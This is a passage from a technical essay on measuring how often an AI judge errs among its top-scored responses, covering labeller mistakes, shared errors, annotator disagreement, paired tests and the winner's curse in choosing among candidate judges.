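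The auditor would need about 8,700 verdicts known to be right to reduce the uncertainty from the flip rate to half a percentage point. If experts have to establish those verdicts, it would be better to have them label 3,000 random tail responses, which would measure the judge's own error rate to the same precision. The correction makes more sense when known answers are easy to get, or when one measurement of the labellers can be used in many audits.

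This works only if the labellers make mistakes equally often in each audit, just as carrying a judge's error rates from one policy to another works only if those rates are the same for both. Labellers might well make more mistakes in the tail, where wrong answers may be more polished. Dobi and colleagues warn that error rates measured on a convenient set of items can be wrong for the items that count most, so they draw the items they check from the same weighted sample as the estimate.

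Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, an auditor of the invented judge's tail could skip the correction only if labellers flipped fewer than about 0.2% of labels.

### Labellers miss more when errors are rare

How often labellers make mistakes also depends on how rare the errors are. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin et al., 2026) reanalysed laboratory experiments in which students looked at images of white blood cells and decided whether each was a blast, a type of cancerous cell. The students knew what share of the images were blasts. When 10% were blasts, students missed 51.1% of them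 on average. As blasts became more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

At the 10% level, misses rose as the researchers went from one vote per image to seven. If each person is wrong more than half the time, a majority is wrong even more often.

The errors in the invented judge's tail are one-fifth as common as those blasts. Labellers who read a response and look up a dose may be less prone to the effect than people who glance at a cell, so the 51% shouldn't be used directly in a correction. But if labellers did miss half of the judge's serious errors and wrongly reported errors on 1% of its right verdicts, the apparent error rate would be 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 2.0%. This would match the true rate by coincidence, but about half of the apparent errors would be false and would mislead a developer who used them to find out what the judge gets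 wrong.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. They kept blasts at 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition, so the experiment tested remedies, not the effect of rarity. A third of the images people saw were known cases mixed in with the rest, and people received feedback on these. The researchers set the share of blasts among the known cases to either 20% or 50%, and asked for either a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

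With 20% blasts among the seeded cases and yes-or-no answers, a majority vote of nine people missed 28% of the blasts. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. Asking for probabilities and averaging them also reduced misses in the 20% condition. The lowest miss rate in that condition, about 9%, came from probabilities that the researchers had also recalibrated. They changed each probability q to q′ according to

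ln[q′/(1 − q′)] = α ln[q/(1 − q)] + β,

with α and β fitted to the seeded cases. If α and β are both 1, for example, a probability of 30% becomes 54%, which turns a "no" into a "yes".

They recalibrated each person's ratings and then the group average. The second step was essential because recalibrating individuals alone raised their miss rate from 35–40% to about 60%. In one example, about three-quarters of the images that the group rated between 29% and 43% after the first step were blasts, and the second step moved many of these above 50%.

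This remedy reduces misses but increases false alarms. That is worthwhile for a hospital looking for cancer, but it can easily make an auditor's estimate of a rare error rate worse. The recalibrated groups still raised false alarms on about 3% of the other images. With 9% misses and 3% false alarms, the apparent rate in the invented judge's tail would be 4.8%, more than twice the true rate.

Seeded cases are still useful because they measure r and f for the labellers doing the audit. But somebody has already caught every seeded error, so these errors are probably easier to spot than those still hidden in the tail, and the measured r is likely to be too high. The auditor should also mix flagged and unflagged responses together and hide the flags. Fewer than one in 200 verdicts on the unflagged responses is a serious error, so labellers who got them as a separate batch might well stop looking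 carefully, and each error they missed there would count for much more than one missed in the flagged group.

### Repeated labels

The simplest way to reduce random mistakes is to ask more people. If three labellers each flip 5% of labels independently, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

The apparent error rate then falls from 6.8% to 2.7%. The Rogan–Gladen correction also becomes much less sensitive to the assumed flip rate. An auditor who assumes that each labeller flips 4% of labels would get a corrected rate of 2.2% instead of 3.0%, and one who assumes 6% would get 1.7% instead of 0.9%.

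A third label is needed only when the first two disagree, because two matching labels form a majority. At this flip rate, the first two disagree on 9.5% of responses, so 500 responses need about 1,050 labels instead of 1,500. After correction, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.73 points. Labeling 1,050 different responses once each would give a standard deviation of 0.86 points, so repeating labels is better here even before considering fragility.

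Majority voting works only if the labellers make independent mistakes. Suppose 2% of responses fool every labeller, perhaps because the correct dose appears only in a source that none of them checks. If each labeller also independently mislabels enough other responses to reach a total error rate of 5%, a majority of three is wrong 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% if all their mistakes were independent. Adding more labellers can't bring this below 2%.

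Dobi and colleagues compared single reviews by trained but non-expert reviewers with majority votes of three, using expert labels as the standard. Majority votes caught 3.3 percentage points more of the violations in one policy area and 2.8 more in another, with false-positive rates 1.9 and 1.3 points lower. In the second area, an AI model caught 8.2 points more than a single reviewer, so single reviewers must have missed at least 8.2% of violations. If reviewers' mistakes were independent, majority voting should have cut the miss rate by at least 6 points, unless single reviewers missed more than a third of violations. The actual reduction of 2.8 points suggests that reviewers made many of the same mistakes.

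### When one response fools both judge and labeller

Labellers can also make the same mistakes as the judge. If a response cites a paper that sounds real but doesn't exist, the judge may accept the citation, and so may a labeller in a hurry. Their verdicts then agree, so the judge's error isn't counted.

A verdict looks wrong when either the judge or the labeller is wrong, but not both. If the judge is wrong on a share p of responses, the labeller on a share e, and both on a share c, then

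apparent rate = p + e − 2c.

With independent mistakes, c is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%, which gives the earlier 6.8%. If the label error rate stays at 5% but labellers accept half of the invented judge's serious errors, the apparent rate falls to 5.0%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction for 5% independent flips gives an estimate of exactly zero. If labellers accept all of those errors, the apparent rate is 3.0%, and every apparent error is a verdict that the judge got right.

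Chavoshi and colleagues calculated how much shared mistakes can matter in a diagnostic example. The system in the example detects 95% of diseased scans and clears 95% of healthy ones. Disease prevalence is 10%, and the labels are right on 90% of diseased scans and 95% of healthy ones. Measured against these labels, the system's detection rate can be anywhere from 63% to 100%, depending on how often the system and the labels are wrong on the same scans. It is 65% if their mistakes are independent, so shared mistakes could make the system look much better.

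Selection makes the judge and human labellers more likely to make the same mistakes in the judge's tail than in a random sample. Best-of-n and training favour responses that the judge overrates, and some of the features that mislead a judge, such as a confident tone or plausible references, can also mislead people. Hiding the judge's verdict from labellers stops them from copying it, but the same response can still mislead them. To avoid this, labellers need information that the judge didn't have, such as a medical database or the text of the cited paper, and enough time to use it.

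### Adjudicating only the disagreements

Experts can correct label mistakes, but their time is expensive. An auditor might ask an expert to check only the responses on which the judge and the labeller disagree, which for the invented judge is about 34 of 500. If the expert is always right and the label mistakes are independent, about 9.5 of these are real judge errors on average. That gives an estimated error rate of 1.9%, close to the true 2.0%.

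This estimate is still biased, because the expert can remove false errors from the count but can't add missed ones. If labellers miss half of the judge's errors, the estimate is 1.0%, and if they miss all of them, it is zero. The judge's verdicts determine which labels are rechecked, so they partly determine the standard used to test the judge.

Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepant analysis. According to Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating how accurate a test is. Subtil and colleagues also found cases where it was the least biased of several imperfect choices. In their main example, 10% of patients have a disease, and a new test detects 90% of cases and clears 90% of healthy patients. Researchers have only two older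 tests to check it against, each of which detects 60% of cases and clears 95% of healthy patients. When all three tests make independent mistakes, their formulas give these results:

| Standard for judging the new test | Apparent share of cases detected | Apparent share of healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One older test | 56% | 86% |
| Diseased if either older test is positive | 49% | 88% |
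| Diseased only if both are positive | 85% | 85% |
| Second older test settles disagreements between the new test and the first | 94% | 89% |
| The truth | 90% | 90% |

Settling disagreements gives the closest figures, but it overstates the share of cases detected, while the other standards understate it. Overstating is the worse error in an audit meant to catch a dangerous judge, because it makes the judge look better than it is. The table is also based on the assumption that the judge and the labeller make mistakes independently, so it is of little use for responses that fool both.

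The next table compares the remedies on 500 responses from the invented judge's tail. In the last column, all ordinary labellers miss the same half of the judge's serious errors. Their other mistakes are independent and bring their total error rate to 5%. The comparison assumes that experts are always right.

| Method | Labels needed | Average estimate, independent mistakes | Average estimate, half of errors fool labellers |
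|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 500 ordinary | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| One label, corrected for 5% flips | 500 ordinary, plus known cases | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Majority of three | about 1,050 ordinary | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Expert settles disagreements with the judge | 500 ordinary, 25–34 expert | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Expert labels everything | 500 expert | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Only the last method gives the right answer in both cases. An auditor can also remove the bias with less expert work by sending the expert all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. If the expert checks 100 of the 466 agreements, each missed error found counts as 4.66 errors. The estimate is then correct on average, but imprecise. If the expert finds no missed errors among the 100, then by the rule of three the rate among the agreements could still be as high as about 3%, which is higher than the rate the auditor set out to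 measure.

### Several imperfect measurements

Sometimes no expert is available, and experts make mistakes too. Choi and colleagues point out that one fallible label per response can't determine the judge's true error rate if nobody knows how often labellers are wrong. An apparent error rate of 6.8% could come from a judge with a 2% error rate and 5% of the labels flipped, or from a judge with a 6.8% error rate and perfect labels.

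Labelling each response more than once helps an auditor estimate the labellers' error rates. Two labellers who each flip a share e of labels independently will disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of responses. If they disagree on 9.5% and each is right more often than not, e is 5%. With three labellers, the auditor can allow each a different miss rate and false-alarm rate. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. These are just enough to solve for seven unknowns: the true error rate, three miss rates and three false-alarm rates. Statisticians call this a latent class model, because nobody observes the true class. Dawid and Skene published a well-known version for fallible observers in 1979.

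The model depends on labellers' mistakes being independent given the true answer. In the earlier example, every labeller mislabels the same 2% of responses, and each flips 5% of labels in total. Two labellers would disagree on only 5.8% of responses, so the auditor would conclude that each flips 3% of labels. If the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, correcting the apparent rate of 6.8% with this figure gives 4.0%, twice the true rate. High agreement between labellers can mean that they are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

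Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, weaken this assumption. Their method combines three or more imperfect measurements, from people or AI models. Mistakes need to be independent only among responses with the same observed features, such as length, difficulty or a numerical summary of the text. If every labeller does worse on long responses, the method can account for this by including length as a feature. It can't account for causes of shared mistakes that the features don't capture. For example, a numerical summary of the text may not distinguish a false citation from a real one.

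They suggest using AI models from different families and varying the instructions, so that the measurements share fewer mistakes. Adding a fourth measurement also lets the auditor partly check the assumption behind the simple model. Four yes-or-no labels provide 15 independent numbers for the model's nine unknowns, so the auditor can see whether the observed patterns fit. A poor fit is good evidence that the assumption is wrong. A good fit is only weak evidence that it is right, because models with different assumptions about shared mistakes can fit the same data equally well and still give different accuracy estimates, a result that Subtil and colleagues cite from Albert and Dodd.

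## Preferences on which annotators disagree

Someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and another is 53, and annotators (people who compare or rate responses) disagree about which is better. An annotator who prefers the short response hasn't made a mistake, unlike a labeller who accepts a dangerous dose, and no expert can say which vote is correct.

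A vote against the majority can be a mistake, a real difference of preference, or an answer made up on the spot by someone who had no preference. More time or better information should correct a mistake. A real preference should be the same a week later, while a made-up answer may change with the wording of the question. A single vote looks the same in all three cases, and corrections for label errors only make sense for mistakes.

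### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies why annotators disagree in two datasets. MultiPref, the source of the necklace question, has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four votes each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The paper calls a pair divergent if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

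The researchers then read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
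| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal compared with another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| A refusal compared with an answer | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

A minority of these disagreements are over errors in a response, which some annotators may miss or think unimportant. In most of the others, a majority vote reflects the more popular style or the more popular reading of the prompt.

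The researchers inferred the causes from the text and agreed only moderately on them (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They didn't ask annotators to vote again, so the table can't show how many of these preferences were stable.

### Annotators who change their minds

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They were comparing answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they had good reason to hold real preferences. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. This figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, although with so few repeats the difference could be chance.

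Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some votes don't record a preference at all. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses such votes to train reward models.) In one dataset, an annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They found 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real attitude, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, four to problems such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, and the classification depends partly on the researchers' view of which content could support a preference.

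In a second dataset, annotators rated how harmful requests were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the time an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests and raised the average harm rating. The remaining annotators weren't necessarily better, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent. The filter may therefore partly select for strictness.

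*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people compared chatbot responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't object in 91% of the 200 trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. This is good evidence that explanations are a poor check on votes, but weaker evidence that the votes were arbitrary, because people could no longer see both responses and may have trusted the page. The 91% is also not a label error rate, because nobody swaps responses in ordinary annotation.

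AI judges are not an obvious substitute for human annotators. Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI judges, and most detected the swap when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When that reasoning was removed, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the wrong choice rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Repeated votes can separate lasting differences between people from changes of mind. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives the formula

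D_diff − D_same = τ/2.

D_diff is the probability that two annotators disagree about a pair, and D_same is the probability that one annotator gives different answers to that pair on two occasions. If votes count as +1 or −1, τ is the variance between annotators' long-run average votes.

Suppose votes on a pair split 60 to 40, so two random annotators disagree 48% of the time. If each annotator would always repeat their own vote, D_same is zero and all the disagreement is persistent. If each annotator instead picks the popular response at random 60% of the time, D_same is also 48% and τ is zero. The formula assumes that annotators don't just remember their first answer when they vote again. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that persistent disagreement doesn't have to be a difference in values, because one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean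 supportive.

### What counts as an error

Suppose an auditor takes pairs of responses from the invented judge's tail and asks people which response they prefer. Votes split 60 to 40 on 30% of the pairs and 95 to 5 on the rest, and the judge always sides with the majority. If the auditor compares each verdict with one random annotator's vote, the apparent error rate is

0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 5% = 15.5%.

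No judge could do better on these pairs, yet the figure is nearly eight times the invented judge's serious-error rate of 2.0%.

Collecting more votes per pair lowers the apparent error rate only slowly, from 11.1% against a majority of three annotators to 9.6% against a majority of five. Identifying the true majority 95% of the time on a pair that splits annotators 60–40 would take about 65 votes.

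The judge's error rate could also differ greatly between groups while averaging 15.5%. Suppose that in the 60–40 pairs, the 60% are beginners, who want simple explanations, and the 40% are specialists, who want technical ones. The error rate is then 3.5% for beginners and 33.5% for specialists. A developer building a tool for specialists should report the 33.5%, and the auditor will need enough specialists to measure it. However, that rate can't be used to estimate how often the judge errs for anyone else.

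The next table compares four possible judges on the same pairs. The last column is the average gap between the share of annotators who prefer a response and how often the judge picks it. The majority columns assume that the auditor knows the true majority.

| Judge | Error against the majority | Error against a random annotator | Error against the majority, clear pairs only | Distance from the votes |
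|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the majority | 0% | 15.5% | 0% | 15.5 points |
| Sides with the minority on half the 60–40 pairs | 15% | 18.5% | 0% | 18.5 points |
| Sides with the minority on 5% of the 95–5 pairs | 3.5% | 18.7% | 5% | 18.7 points |
| Picks each response as often as annotators do | 15.5% | 21.1% | 5% | 0 points |

Error against the majority treats a 51–49 split like a unanimous vote, so it ignores how many annotators disagreed. Error against a random annotator can't distinguish the judge in the second row, which has unpopular taste, from the judge in the third row, which picks responses that nearly everyone rejects. The third judge is probably more dangerous. Restricting the test to pairs on which annotators clearly agree reveals the third judge's errors but gives the second judge a perfect score.

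Distance from the votes rewards a judge for predicting when people disagree, so it favours the last judge, even though that judge sometimes picks responses that 95% of people reject. The distance is also hard to measure with few votes. With four votes per pair, a judge that matches the true shares exactly will appear to be about 12 points off.

The result also depends on the choice of annotators. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) gives each annotator equal weight, so the most prolific ones don't dominate. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method that compares a model with each annotator's stable opinion instead of a single vote. If the 5% minority votes were slips and the 60–40 splits were stable, this method would lower the 15.5% to 12%.

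A rating form can itself create disagreement when it makes people choose one answer but they would accept several. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can affect the evaluation of five AI judges of toxic comments. The data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how often people who gave either answer would also have accepted "toxic". If they never would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same allow-or-block decision as people on 61% of comments, and Mistral Small on 6%. If they would 40% of the time, the figures were 42% and 100%.

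Mistral Small's figures look like those of a judge that calls nearly everything toxic, so its 100% is weak evidence that it judges well. Still, the original votes can't show which assumption is right. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting annotators select every answer they consider reasonable.

### Disagreement about good responses

Annotators might disagree most in the tail, where both responses are often good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that its researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, between a basic model's summary and one written by a person. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest, where both summaries came from the same trained policy. They agreed on about 95% of the cases they had discussed. Discussion may have exposed mistakes, or some researchers may have persuaded others.

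More recent work shows the same pattern. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared closely matched stories by leading models. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the same annotators voted 7–0 on some pairs that clearly differed in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports much higher agreement on three clearly different systems than on six that included several of similar quality. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker et al., 2025) tracked how people read 1,000 pairs of responses, with three annotators per pair. Agreement was lower when annotators read for longer and moved more between the prompt and the responses, which suggests that those annotators were unsure.

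This is decent evidence that people disagree more when responses are close in quality. It doesn't show that they disagree more because the responses are good, since two equally bad responses might divide them just as much. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) notes a similar difficulty with reward models. Good responses may take more skill to tell apart, but they are also rarer in the training data and closer together in score.

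Annotators could disagree often about the best responses simply because those responses are close in quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best 1% of responses are only about a third as spread out as all responses. But the judge's tail contains responses with high scores, and some of them are bad. The judge might give similar scores to a sound answer and one with an invented citation, but the two differ greatly in quality, and annotators who check the citation should agree on which is better.

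### Dropping contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues recommend using an AI judge to evaluate the general abilities of language models only on examples where annotators largely agree. In their tests, an AI judge declared a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed (73.8%) as on pairs where they agreed (73.1%). Declaring a winner when annotators disagree can penalise a model for a reasonable policy. In six ambiguous examples from another benchmark, one model asked the user for clarification, and the judge marked it down in five.

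An auditor could apply the same rule when testing the judge, but the test would then cover fewer cases. In the worked example, the rule removes 30% of the tail. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only votes for a "much better" response because the weaker preferences had proved unreliable, and this left 291 of 821 usable judgments.

A filter based on a few votes also makes mistakes. If the auditor keeps only pairs on which three annotators agree, the filter drops 14% of the 95–5 pairs, and about one in eight of the remaining pairs is still a 60–40 pair. A judge that always sides with the true majority would have an apparent error rate of 2.8%, because all three annotators sometimes hold the minority view.

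Contested pairs may also contain some of the judge's worst errors. A false citation that convinces half the annotators produces a split vote, just as a difference in taste does. If excluding contested pairs removes half of the hypothetical judge's serious errors and 30% of everything else, the measured rate of serious errors falls from 2.0% to 1.4%. The auditor should therefore report how much of the tail was removed and, if possible, a separate error rate for the excluded pairs.

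Contested pairs may also be worth keeping in training data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, removing low-confidence labels generally made the reward model less accurate. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that models trained only on high-agreement pairs may learn superficial signs of quality, although the lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst results. Wu found that reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed what a reward model learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Annotators without a preference would do less harm than reversed labels, since a random label matches the original half the time.

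### Replacing preferences with correctness

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by asking whether a response is correct instead of whether people like it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) uses both criteria in a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

The preference part has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. Frick and colleagues excluded ties when calculating accuracy. The most accurate judge, a combination of several language models, matched 68.6% of the votes. Each pair has only one vote, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining 31.4% is judge error. If opinions divided as in the worked example, the highest possible accuracy would be 84.5%.

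For the correctness part of the benchmark, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. They checked the responses with software, so the results don't depend on annotators' tastes, but the benchmark is poorly suited to finding rare errors. With a few exceptions, it excludes prompts on which more than 90% or fewer than 10% of the responses were correct. A prompt is therefore normally excluded if only one of a policy's 32 responses is wrong, even if the judge gives that response the highest score.

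Frick and colleagues also used nine reward models to train copies of the same language model, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicted these votes better than its accuracy on correctness did. This is not very surprising, because the human preferences and the votes both came from Chatbot Arena. When the researchers adjusted the final ranking for style, the preference measures predicted it slightly less well, and the correctness measures predicted it as well as before.

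Correctness checks don't cover tone, clarity, length or whether a refusal was reasonable. They can also pass a response that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. For the hypothetical judge, an auditor can check doses against a medical database and report the 2.0% serious-error rate separately from disagreement over style. If the two were combined, most of the "errors" would be differences in taste, and a large increase in dangerous verdicts would barely change the total.

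## Comparing several candidate judges

A developer usually has several candidate judges to compare, perhaps 20 with different underlying models, training data or instructions, and wants the one with the lowest tail error rate. In the simplest case, the developer finishes all 20 before anyone labels a response. If the developer adjusts judges in response to earlier results, adaptive overfitting becomes a further problem.

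Even when the candidates are fixed, comparing them takes far more labels than measuring one. The judge that scores best will also usually look better than it is.

### Telling a 2% error rate from a 1% rate

Suppose a rival judge has a serious-error rate of 1% in its own top 1% of scores, half the invented judge's 2.0%. People label n responses from each judge's tail, and the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both judges had the same tail error rate. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant.

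The power of the comparison is its chance of giving a significant result when the difference is real. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.80 times the standard deviation of the measured one. The result is significant at 1.96 standard deviations, and the other 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that point from 50% to 80%. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, each judge therefore needs

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

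For error rates of 2% and 1%, n is about 2,300 labels per judge, or 4,600 in total. With only 500 labels per judge, the chance of detecting the difference is about one in four. Any statistically significant difference would also be an overestimate of the true 1-point gap, because the measured gap must exceed about 1.5 points to be significant.

Choosing the better of two judges takes fewer labels than proving that it is better. With 500 labels each, the invented judge would make fewer errors than its better rival only about 7% of the time, so a developer who chose the judge with fewer errors would usually choose the better one.

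With 20 judges there are 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good and the auditor tested every pair at the 5% level, an average of about 9.5 pairs would appear to differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.026%. That raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.65 and the required sample to about 6,000 labels per judge, or 120,000 in total.

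Labelling errors make this much worse. If labellers flip 5% of labels at random, the two rates appear as 6.8% and 5.9%. The gap is slightly smaller and the noise is much greater, so comparing even two judges would take about 11,500 labels for each.

### Paired comparisons

When two judges assess the same responses, one set of gold labels serves both. To compare their error rates, the auditor needs only the discordant cases, where exactly one judge is wrong. If the judges have the same error rate, each discordant case is equally likely to count against either of them. McNemar's test checks whether the observed split is consistent with this.

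Suppose one judge makes ten errors on 500 shared responses and another makes five, with two errors in common. The discordant cases, which only one judge gets wrong, then split 8 to 3. Eleven fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 23% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the judges' error rates differ. With five discordant cases, even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 6.25%. The smallest split that is significant at the 5% level is 6–0, with a p-value of 3.1%.

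When there are many discordant cases, auditors often use an approximation. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in language models' responses, gives it as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the two kinds of discordant case. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Pairing helps most when judges make the same errors. If the worse judge also makes half of the better judge's errors, telling a 2% error rate from a 1% error rate takes about 1,600 shared responses, and if it makes all of them, about 780. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the saving on real benchmark results, using 40 comparisons of five language models across four tasks. Treating the two models' results as independent required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as pairing them.

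Related questions can cancel this reduction in the number of questions needed. Kotawala also examined two models whose scores differed by 6.6 points on a 14-subject benchmark. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect this gap. But the gap was concentrated in a few subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the 12,032 questions in the benchmark. Fourteen subjects are too few to estimate that correction precisely, but an increase this large is hard to dismiss.

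### Judges with different tails

Pairing works less well for tail error rates because the responses in the tail differ from judge to judge. If two judges' scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, only about 54% of the responses in one judge's top 1% are also in the other's.

Testing both judges on one judge's tail biases the comparison against that judge. Suppose a rival also has a 2% error rate in its own tail, and people label 500 responses from the invented judge's tail. The invented judge is wrong on ten of these, but the rival may be wrong on only two, because it did not give most of them its highest scores. If both judges are wrong on one response, the invented judge alone is wrong on nine and the rival alone on one, which gives a p-value of 2%. The rival looks significantly better, although the two judges would be equally bad for selection. A sample from the rival's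 tail could just as easily favour the invented judge. A developer who tests new candidates on the current judge's highest-scored responses should therefore expect the new ones to look good.

Medical statisticians face a similar difficulty when they compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients. *Compbdt* (Roldán-Nofuentes, 2020) describes a program for this comparison. The program can use McNemar's test to compare how often the tests detect a disease, because both detection rates are calculated over the same diseased patients. A test's positive predictive value is the share of its own positive results that are correct, so the denominator differs between tests, and the program compares these values separately from the detection rates. A judge's tail error rate resembles one minus the positive predictive value, with the items in the judge's tail in place of the positive results.

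An auditor can recover part of the benefit of pairing by combining the two judges' tails and labelling a random sample of the combined set. A response counts against a judge only if it is in that judge's tail and the judge's verdict on it is wrong. If the tails are the same size and the judges have equal tail error rates, a sampled response is as likely to count against only the first judge as against only the second, so McNemar's test remains valid.

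The saving depends on how much the tails overlap. Suppose again that, within the overlap, the worse judge shares half of the better judge's errors. Distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 1% rate takes about 1,600 labels in total if the tails are identical, 2,800 if they share 54% of their responses, and 4,700 if they share none. With no overlap, the auditor saves nothing compared with drawing a separate sample for each judge.

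### The winner's curse

Suppose 20 candidate judges all have a true tail error rate of 2%, and people label an independent sample of 500 tail responses for each. Each judge makes ten errors on average, but the counts vary by chance, and the developer picks the judge with the fewest errors.

Let X be one judge's number of errors. The lowest of J counts is at least k only if all J of them are, which happens with probability P(X ≥ k)ᴶ. Adding these probabilities gives the average lowest count:

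E[lowest] = P(X ≥ 1)ᴶ + P(X ≥ 2)ᴶ + P(X ≥ 3)ᴶ + …

For 20 judges the sum is 4.7 errors, so the winner's measured rate averages about 0.9%, less than half its true rate. This bias is called the winner's curse, and it arises because the judge with the lowest measured rate usually had a lucky sample. The measured rate of a judge chosen in advance is right on average.

| Judges, all with a true rate of 2% | Average lowest measured rate | Chance that the lowest is 1% or less | Chance that its 95% interval lies entirely below 2% |
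|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 13% | 2% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 29% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 74% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.6% | over 99% | 63% |

The last column uses the exact interval. For a single judge, the true rate is above this interval only 1% of the time, but for the winner of 20 it is above the interval 18% of the time. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the auditor chose the judge before seeing the results.

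Adding labels reduces the bias slowly, because the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With 5,000 labels per judge, the winner among 20 judges would still appear to have an error rate of about 1.6%. Reducing the bias to 0.1 percentage points would take nearly 70,000 labels per judge.

The winner's curse is weaker when the judges are tested on the same sample. If the 500 shared responses happen to be easy, all the measured error rates fall together, and no judge gains an advantage. If errors on the shared responses have a correlation of 0.5 between judges, the bias falls by about 30%. Because judges have different tails, their tail samples overlap less, so sharing reduces the bias less for auditors of tail error rates than for benchmark designers.

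Real differences between judges also weaken the winner's curse, because skill then decides the winner more often than luck does. But these differences can be hard to detect. If one judge has a true error rate of 1% and 19 others have a rate of 2%, the better judge makes the fewest errors on 500 labels only 40% of the time and ties for the fewest another 16%. The developer would therefore fail to choose the better judge about half the time, even though 500 labels worked well for choosing between two judges.

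### The worst category

Looking for the highest rate creates the opposite bias. Suppose an auditor labels 500 responses from one judge's tail, with 20 from each of 25 subjects, and the true error rate is 2% in every subject. Two errors in a subject give it a measured rate of 10%. The chance of two or more errors among 20 labels is

1 − 0.98²⁰ − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ = 6.0%,

so the chance that at least one of the 25 subjects has a measured rate of 10% or more is 1 − 0.94²⁵, or about 79%. The worst subject's measured rate averages 9.8%, nearly five times its true rate.

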